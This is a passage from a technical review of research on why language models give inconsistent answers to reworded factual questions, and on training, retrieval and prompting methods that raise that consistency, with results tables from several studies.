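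The three steps of recall were more informative. In all ten tuned versions, the subject's vector pointed to more of the subject's attributes than it did in the base model. The researchers found no evidence that tuning improved the models' representation of the relation. For the third step, they measured the extraction rate, or how often the model's final answer is already the top token in what attention adds. Tuned versions with higher extraction rates had higher agreement, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 in seven layers between the 13th and the 21st.

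These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from ten versions of one model, and the researchers checked many layers, which makes it easier to find a high correlation by chance. The base model had one of the highest extraction rates but lower agreement than most of the tuned versions, which Fierro and colleagues attribute to its poorer recall of subject attributes. Two tuned versions recalled attributes better than the base model but had no better agreement, which the researchers attribute to weaker extraction. It is plausible that both recall and extraction have to work, but the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

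Confidence could also explain the correlation. A model that strongly favours one answer may reach it in earlier layers and repeat it in other wordings, without either causing the other. A better test would be to strengthen extraction inside one model and see whether its answers agree more often across wordings. The study also covers only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models extract facts more reliably.

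### Recall and guesswork

A model can also give a right answer without having learned the fact. It may say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tried to separate exact recall from shortcuts like this one and from guesses. They tested GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on ParaRel sentences. They counted an answer as a guess unless it was among the model's top three in at least five wordings. To collect examples of shortcuts, they used sentences about invented people, whom the models could not have learned anything about.

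They then repeated the blocking experiment on GPT-2 XL, with ordinary Wikipedia sentences for comparison. The table shows roughly how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

| Type of answer | Subject blocked | Rest of the sentence blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Compared with recalled facts, guesses depend less on the subject and at least as much on the words around it. That would explain why guesses change when those words change. But the study defines a guess as an answer that does not recur across wordings, so its results are not independent evidence that guesses are inconsistent.

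The internal differences are fairly clear. A small classifier that saw only measurements from inside the model identified the type of answer 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Saynova and colleagues also reviewed the 1,209 facts behind the GPT-2 results of Geva and colleagues. They judged that the model probably used shortcuts for 510 of them and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorised. The three-step account may therefore describe a mix of recall and other ways of reaching the right answer.

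### Facts learned in only one wording

It is hard to know how often a fact appeared in a real model's training data, and in what form. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, got around this by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gives the person's date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". Finally, they asked the same kinds of questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

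| Biographies of each person | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly but could rarely use it to answer a question. Varying the text solved this problem, but making the model more than five times larger, at 682 million parameters, and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not.

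Allen-Zhu and Li investigated why by training a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the training data had one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular combination of birthday, city and university, and had not connected the employer to the person's name, which is all a question supplies. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly 100% of the time as soon as the name had appeared.

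A fact does not always need several wordings of its own, though. The researchers added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, the "celebrities". They tuned the model only on questions about celebrities, then asked it about the original people, who still had one biography each. Accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The varied biographies seem to have taught the model to connect attributes with names in general. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Including questions and answers in pretraining also raised accuracy, to 86.6% with one biography per person.

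These experiments show most clearly that a model can store a fact and still be unable to produce it. They do not measure paraphrase consistency directly, because each attribute had only one question wording. Going from a biography to a question is also a bigger change than going from one question to another. The training data of real models describes most well-known people in many forms, so the results for facts that appear in only one wording are most relevant to obscure facts.

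### Common and rare facts

Obscure facts are also the ones that models mostly acquire as they grow. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They scored recall from 0 to 1 and fitted this formula to 16 models with known sizes:

recall = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

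Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. S stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text, which the researchers could not see. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in recall, and the number of works explains another 18%.

The next table applies the formula to the most and least common topics in the study.

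| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

As models grow, their recall of the common topic starts to level off while their recall of the rare one is only beginning to improve. The papers they recall also become more obscure. Half of the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had at least 2,419 citations, while half of those named by the 405-billion-parameter version had at least 806.

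This pattern could help explain why accuracy sometimes rises faster than agreement. A larger model may answer common questions reliably but also begin to answer some questions about rare facts correctly in only some wordings, which lowers agreement. However, Smith and colleagues used only one prompt, so they did not test whether rare references were more sensitive to wording. Their data are also correlational, and findings about references may not apply to other facts.

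A lack of knowledge can make very small models repeat themselves. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

### Facts that models have stored but do not express

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the strongest models now fail mostly because they can't recall facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could complete the original passage, or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. It counted as knowing the fact if it correctly answered four questions, two in each direction. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

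Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When they could reason before answering, they still failed on 11% to 12%. In the Gemma 3 series, increasing size from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that the model had not stored from 85% to 23%, while the share that it had stored but could not recall grew. Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could directly recall 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

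The definitions exaggerate the gap between storing and knowing. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test independently 90% of the time, it would count as storing 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%. The passage also gives the model much more context than a bare question does. Some failures come from the direction of the question instead of its wording, since GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

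Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests that compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. This is evidence that neither style was easier overall, but the tests compared only the distributions of scores, so the model could still have answered the two versions of a question differently.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found signs of unexpressed knowledge by a different method. The researchers put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a classifier to recognise right answers from the model's internal vectors. It was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than methods that use only the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average, though the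 advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A model's failure to produce an answer, even after many attempts, is therefore poor evidence that it contains no information about that answer. The result doesn't prove that the model "knew" the fact in any ordinary sense, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it and the classifier had learned from about 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so their results don't show how many of these answers the model would produce if the questions were reworded.

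### Why wording still matters

Researchers have proposed or implied at least four reasons why agreement can lag behind accuracy. These reasons are compatible, and some may cause others.

Pretraining does not reward a model for giving the same answer to reworded questions, but a model can still learn to answer reliably. In the synthetic biographies, ordinary next-token prediction was enough when the text was varied. The missing reward may therefore matter mostly for facts that appear in little varied text. The idea that this missing reward causes inconsistent answers would be weakened if adding a penalty for mismatched answers failed to improve agreement on facts outside the training set.

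**Rare facts appear in few wordings.** The biography experiments support this explanation most directly, and the trouble that frontier models have with rare facts is consistent with it. But Calderon and colleagues measured page views and Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works, so neither measured how many wordings a fact appears in. A fact could be common because one sentence was copied a thousand times. The celebrity result also shows that a model can learn to use a fact from one wording if it has seen similar facts in many wordings. If the explanation is right, then among facts mentioned equally often, models should answer more consistently about those with more varied wordings. Finding no such difference in a real training set would count strongly against the explanation. Questions close to Wikipedia's own wording were no easier than natural ones, which also fits the explanation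 somewhat poorly.

**Models learn new facts partially at first.** This explanation fits the fall in agreement between the RoBERTa models trained on 1 million and 100 million words, as well as GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA. However, these results compare different models and don't follow individual facts through training. The explanation would be wrong if, for most facts, models went straight from failing in every wording to succeeding in every wording. Even if it is right, it doesn't explain why some wordings work before others. One possible reason is that the information in the subject's vector is weak and only some wordings can extract it.

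**Surface cues can influence the answer.** Some phrases make particular answers likely whatever the subject. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with London because London often follows "was born in". A different phrase may favour a different city, and the model is most likely to follow the phrase when it has only weak information about the person. The finding that guesses depend more on the rest of the sentence supports this. Cues in the subject's name instead raise agreement, because the name stays the same when the question is reworded. For someone with a Korean-sounding name, the model may answer "South Korea" in every wording, whether or not that is right. To test whether phrases cause disagreement, researchers could use invented names to measure which answer each phrase favours, then check whether the model's answers about real people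 shift in the same direction. If they did not, the phrases would be an unlikely cause.

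## Experiments that train or prompt for agreement directly

BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base, and its agreement on ParaRel is 2.6 points higher. Elazar and colleagues raised BERT-base's agreement by more than twice as much with a short round of extra training that added no parameters. Size was therefore not the only thing limiting its agreement.

### A penalty for mismatched answers

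Pretraining does not compare a model's answers across wordings, so Elazar and colleagues added this comparison as a loss, a number that training minimizes. The loss compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers under each wording. They did not use a count of how often two wordings get different answers, because a tiny change to the parameters usually leaves that count the same, so it can't be used to work out which changes help.

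Let Qₙ(a) be the probability that the model gives to answer a after wording n, counting only the answers on the relation's list. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two wordings are:

D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) = Σₐ Qₙ(a) ln[Qₙ(a) / Qₘ(a)]

It is 0 when both wordings produce the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. The result depends on which wording comes first, so the loss adds both directions, for every pair of wordings:

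consistency loss = Σₙ﹤ₘ [D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + D(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)]

Suppose a model assigns Edinburgh a probability of 0.8 and London 0.2 under one wording, but 0.4 and 0.6 under another. The two-way divergence is about 0.72. If training changes the second pair to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to about 0.05. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that gives London the same high probability under both wordings incurs no penalty, even if London is wrong.

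To stop the model from forgetting what it knew, the researchers combined this loss with BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, using sentences built from the same patterns. They trained on only three relations: the original language of a work, what something is named after, and the network that first broadcast a programme. The table gives results, as percentages, on 25 other relations.

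| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Text prediction only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Text prediction and consistency loss | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Dummy system (always the commonest answer) | 24.4 | 100 | 24.4 |

Training with both losses raised agreement by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.8. The gain in agreement cannot come from learning the tested facts, since the training covered other relations. This gain supports the idea that models are inconsistent partly because pretraining does not penalise mismatched answers. The support is modest because the consistency loss added only 3.1 of the 5.8 points. Text prediction on the patterns accounts for the other 2.7, perhaps because it made the model more familiar with this style of sentence.

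High agreement is of little use without accuracy. The version trained on the consistency loss alone reached 80.8% agreement, almost 23 points above ordinary BERT-base, but its accuracy fell below that of the dummy system. The easiest way to reduce this loss is to produce similar probabilities whatever the sentence says, and a model that does this loses factual knowledge.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the more consistent BERT was better at a practical task. They trained it further on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, and tested it on the original questions and on reworded ones. It did about as well as ordinary BERT on both.

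### Looking the answer up

Developers can let a model look facts up instead of changing how it recalls them. Atlas searches Wikipedia for 20 passages related to the prompt, and a second component, the reader, uses them to produce the answer. Two wordings of a question about Anne Redpath should both lead to passages about her, giving the reader the same evidence each time. Hagström and colleagues tested this on their cleaned-up version of ParaRel. They also ran tests with the search switched off, and others in which the reader received identical passages for every wording.

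| Model | Accuracy (%) | Pairwise agreement (%) | Strict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-base (330 million parameters) | 80 | 74 | 42 |
| Atlas-base, search off | 41 | 60 | 24 |
| Atlas-base, same relevant passages for every wording | 80 | 79 | 48 |
| Atlas-base, same passages about another subject | 42 | 61 | 23 |
| Atlas-base, same random passages | 42 | 58 | 22 |
| LLaMA-65B | 75 | 71 | 43 |

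Atlas-base is slightly more consistent than LLaMA-65B, which has about 200 times as many parameters, and their strict accuracy is almost the same. The comparison somewhat favors Atlas, because its parameter count doesn't include the text it searches, and because the researchers chose a 2017 copy of Wikipedia to match the date of ParaRel's facts.

Retrieval also raised accuracy much more than agreement. Atlas scored 39 points higher in accuracy and 14 points higher in agreement with retrieval than without it. Retrieval removed 66% of the wrong answers but only 35% of the disagreements. Atlas was never trained to work without retrieval, which could exaggerate both gains. However, T5-base, the model Atlas was built from, scored 39% in accuracy and 59% in agreement, about the same as Atlas without retrieval.

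Atlas may answer two wordings of a question differently because the search finds different passages or because the reader uses the same passages differently. The search results did vary with wording. On average, two wordings of a question had 51% of their passages in common, compared with about 1% for questions about different subjects. But giving the reader the same relevant passages every time raised agreement only from 74% to 79%, which removed about a fifth of the disagreement. The rest must arise in the reader, which still receives differently worded prompts.

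The reader was more consistent when it chose an answer that appeared often in the passages. Hagström and colleagues suggest that it may not choose a well-supported answer if that answer would make the sentence awkward. They also cite earlier work in which models ignored supplied text that contradicted the information they had stored.

Using the same passages for every wording of a question raised agreement by 5 points and left accuracy at 80%, so agreement can change without accuracy changing, even in an accurate system. But the passages' relevance mattered more than their sameness, since giving every wording the same irrelevant passages produced no better agreement than giving none.

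### Paraphrasing the question before answering

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained small models to paraphrase a multiple-choice question, check that the same option still fits, and then answer. The questions come from existing benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question. The models therefore saw three wordings of each question, with the answer options in eight different orders.

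Choi's measure starts from a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings and takes the standard deviation of those three figures. XParaCon then averages this over all the questions and converts it to a logarithm:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A rise of 1 in the score means the variation between wordings has halved. A score of 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 25 points, and a score of 3 to 12.5 points. The table converts the published scores for the general-knowledge questions back to points.

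| Family | Accuracy, small model → after tuning (%) | Accuracy, larger model untuned (%) | Variation, small model → after tuning (points) | Variation, larger model untuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 78.1 → 79.8 | 86.9 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral (7B, 24B) | 69.7 → 73.5 | 85.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 (4B, 30B) | 80.2 → 82.1 | 86.6 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 11.4 |

Choi concludes that tuning can make small models about as consistent as much larger ones. But on general knowledge questions, the tuned models' answers still varied more than those of the larger untuned models in the same families. Tuning closed about half of the gap for Llama and Mistral, and about a quarter for Qwen3. On maths questions, the tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more consistent than the 30-billion-parameter one, but it was already ahead before tuning.

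On maths, consistency and accuracy also moved in opposite directions. Llama's variation fell from 26 to 20 points while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5% while its variation rose slightly.

Llama's large improvement on general knowledge may overstate the effect of tuning. Choi kept only questions that the untuned Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in every order of the options for just one or two of the three wordings. Because the questions were chosen for that model's inconsistency, almost any change to it would probably make it look more consistent. Only the tuned models received a prompt that asked for a paraphrase, so some of the improvement may also come from the prompt rather than the tuning.

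Faghih and colleagues tried prompting without training. They asked seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question, use them to understand the question better, and then give one answer. If a model can answer some wordings of a question but not others, one of its own paraphrases might help it recall the fact.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among attempted answers (%) |
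|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
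| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues take as a sign that the method recovers stored knowledge. But for five of those six, wrong answers rose by much more. GPT-3.5 attempted an extra 32% of the questions and got only an extra 3% right, a worse success rate than before, so its gain seems to come more from guessing more often than from better recall. Only GPT-4.1 improved convincingly, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no increase in wrong ones.

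Only GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers, but it also gave far fewer wrong ones, so the answers it attempted became more reliable.

The experiment did not measure whether the models became more consistent. Two users who word the same question differently would trigger different lists of paraphrases, and the final answers could still disagree.

### Training on many versions of an instruction

Zhao and colleagues (2024), unrelated to the MyriadLAMA team, trained models on reworded task instructions in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*. In the first stage of their method, called consistency alignment, the model trains on about ten wordings of each instruction, all paired with the same response. In the second, it responds to each wording and grades its own answers, giving 0 to an answer of the wrong type, 1 to one of the right type with the wrong content,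 and 2 to a correct one. Training then makes the correct answers more probable than the others.

The researchers tested the models on 56 new tasks with ten wordings of each instruction, and GPT-4 judged whether pairs of answers matched. They did not report accuracy. The second figure in each cell is ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a response's wording overlaps with the reference answer's.

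| Model | Before (agreement / ROUGE-L) | Ordinary tuning | Tuning on reworded instructions | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 64.9 / 12.7 | 70.9 / 36.7 | 77.5 / 37.6 | 83.0 / 41.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 79.6 / 16.0 | 80.2 / 39.0 | 82.7 / 40.1 | 83.9 / 41.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4 / 4.9 | 77.0 / 25.6 | 79.2 / 27.3 | 81.1 / 28.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5 / 6.3 | 75.1 / 29.8 | 75.9 / 32.8 | 81.0 / 35.0 |

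Before training, the 13-billion-parameter models were 14 to 15 points more consistent than the 7-billion-parameter ones. Afterwards the difference was less than a point in both families. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can make up for size, at least between two fairly similar sizes. The larger Llama 2 still gave better answers than the smaller one, as measured by ROUGE-L.

Ordinary tuning accounts for much of the improvement, especially for Llama 2 7B. The two stages aimed at consistency added roughly 4 to 12 points beyond that. In the second stage, the model is given the reference answer when it grades its responses. Despite the method's name, this rewards correctness rather than agreement itself, though correct answers tend to match.

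*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, examines what happens during training when a model learns from several wordings at once. For each wording, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. Standard training averages these gradients. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two wordings of the same examples gave gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

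The thesis proposes merging the gradients differently. One version discards the smallest 20% of values in each gradient. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size, and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give a parameter values of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives about +1.3, while this method gives +2.5.

The thesis compares this with training on one wording, training on all wordings in random order, and adding a consistency penalty much like the one Elazar and colleagues used. It tests the models on 11 new tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each cell gives the ROUGE-L score, then the variance of that score across wordings of the same example. The variance covers only examples that the model solved in at least one wording.

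| Model | One wording | All wordings, shuffled | Consistency penalty | Merged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.2 / 0.114 | 52.1 / 0.124 | 50.0 / 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.1 / 0.133 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 54.1 / 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 / 0.036 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 64.3 / 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 / 0.033 | 59.9 / 0.033 | 56.9 / 0.036 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

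Merging cut the variance of the two small models roughly in half compared with shuffled training, but lowered ROUGE-L by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Size made a bigger difference. The 8-billion-parameter models varied less after training on a single wording than the small models did with the best method. Merging brought little or no benefit at 8 billion parameters, but the reason is uncertain. Those models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and the thesis suggests that merging may work badly with LoRA.

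Lower variance again did not always mean better answers. For four of the six difficult examples examined by hand in the thesis, the merged-gradient Llama gave the same answer under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The thesis also tested whether making a model's internal vectors more alike makes its answers more alike. This version of the training pulled together the vectors for different wordings of an example and pushed apart those for different examples. The vectors of both small models changed as intended, but the models' answers became no more consistent, and the smaller model's ROUGE-L score dropped by 4.4 points. This result is stronger evidence that similar vectors do not guarantee similar answers than the weak correlations on ParaRel were.

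### Cost, new facts and new wordings

Some of these methods cost extra only during training, while others cost extra every time someone asks a question.

| Method | Cost of training | Extra cost per question | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | Three passes over facts from three relations | None | Relations and their wordings |
| Retrieval (Atlas) | Training a search component and a reader | A search and 20 passages to read | Nothing held back, but the answers are usually in the searched text |
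| RoParQ tuning | LoRA on about 2,200 general and 5,000 maths questions | Writing a paraphrase | Questions, from the same benchmarks and paraphrasing models |
| Self-paraphrasing | None | Writing several paraphrases | Not applicable, and no measure of agreement |
| Consistency alignment | Two rounds of tuning, with graded answers in between | None | Tasks and instructions |
| Merged gradients | A separate gradient for every wording, and 6 to 10 hours per run | None | Tasks and instructions |

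Adding more wordings does not always help. Zhao and colleagues held the amount of training data fixed and found that ten versions of each instruction worked better than one, but 20 or 30 worked worse, because each task then had fewer distinct examples. In the thesis, extra wordings generally helped, but each one helped less than the last.

Evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of a consistency penalty carry over to new material. Elazar and colleagues' penalty improved agreement on relations that BERT had not trained on. In the thesis, a similar penalty made the two Llama models' output probabilities more alike on new examples of the training tasks, but that advantage disappeared on new tasks. With both Qwen3 models, answers varied more after training with the penalty than after training on a single wording. The results may differ because of how closely each test resembled the training.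 BERT always had to fill a blank from a list, whereas the thesis trained models on tasks such as summarization and tested them on quite different ones.

Retrieval handles new facts most easily, because it only requires adding a document to the searched text, with no further training. It is less dependable with new wordings, since most of Atlas's remaining disagreement came from the reader rather than the search. Among the methods that change the model itself, only the consistency loss has been tested on entirely new types of fact, using a 110-million-parameter model that chose its answers from a list. Choi tested RoParQ tuning on reworded questions held out from training, but they came from the same benchmarks as the training questions.
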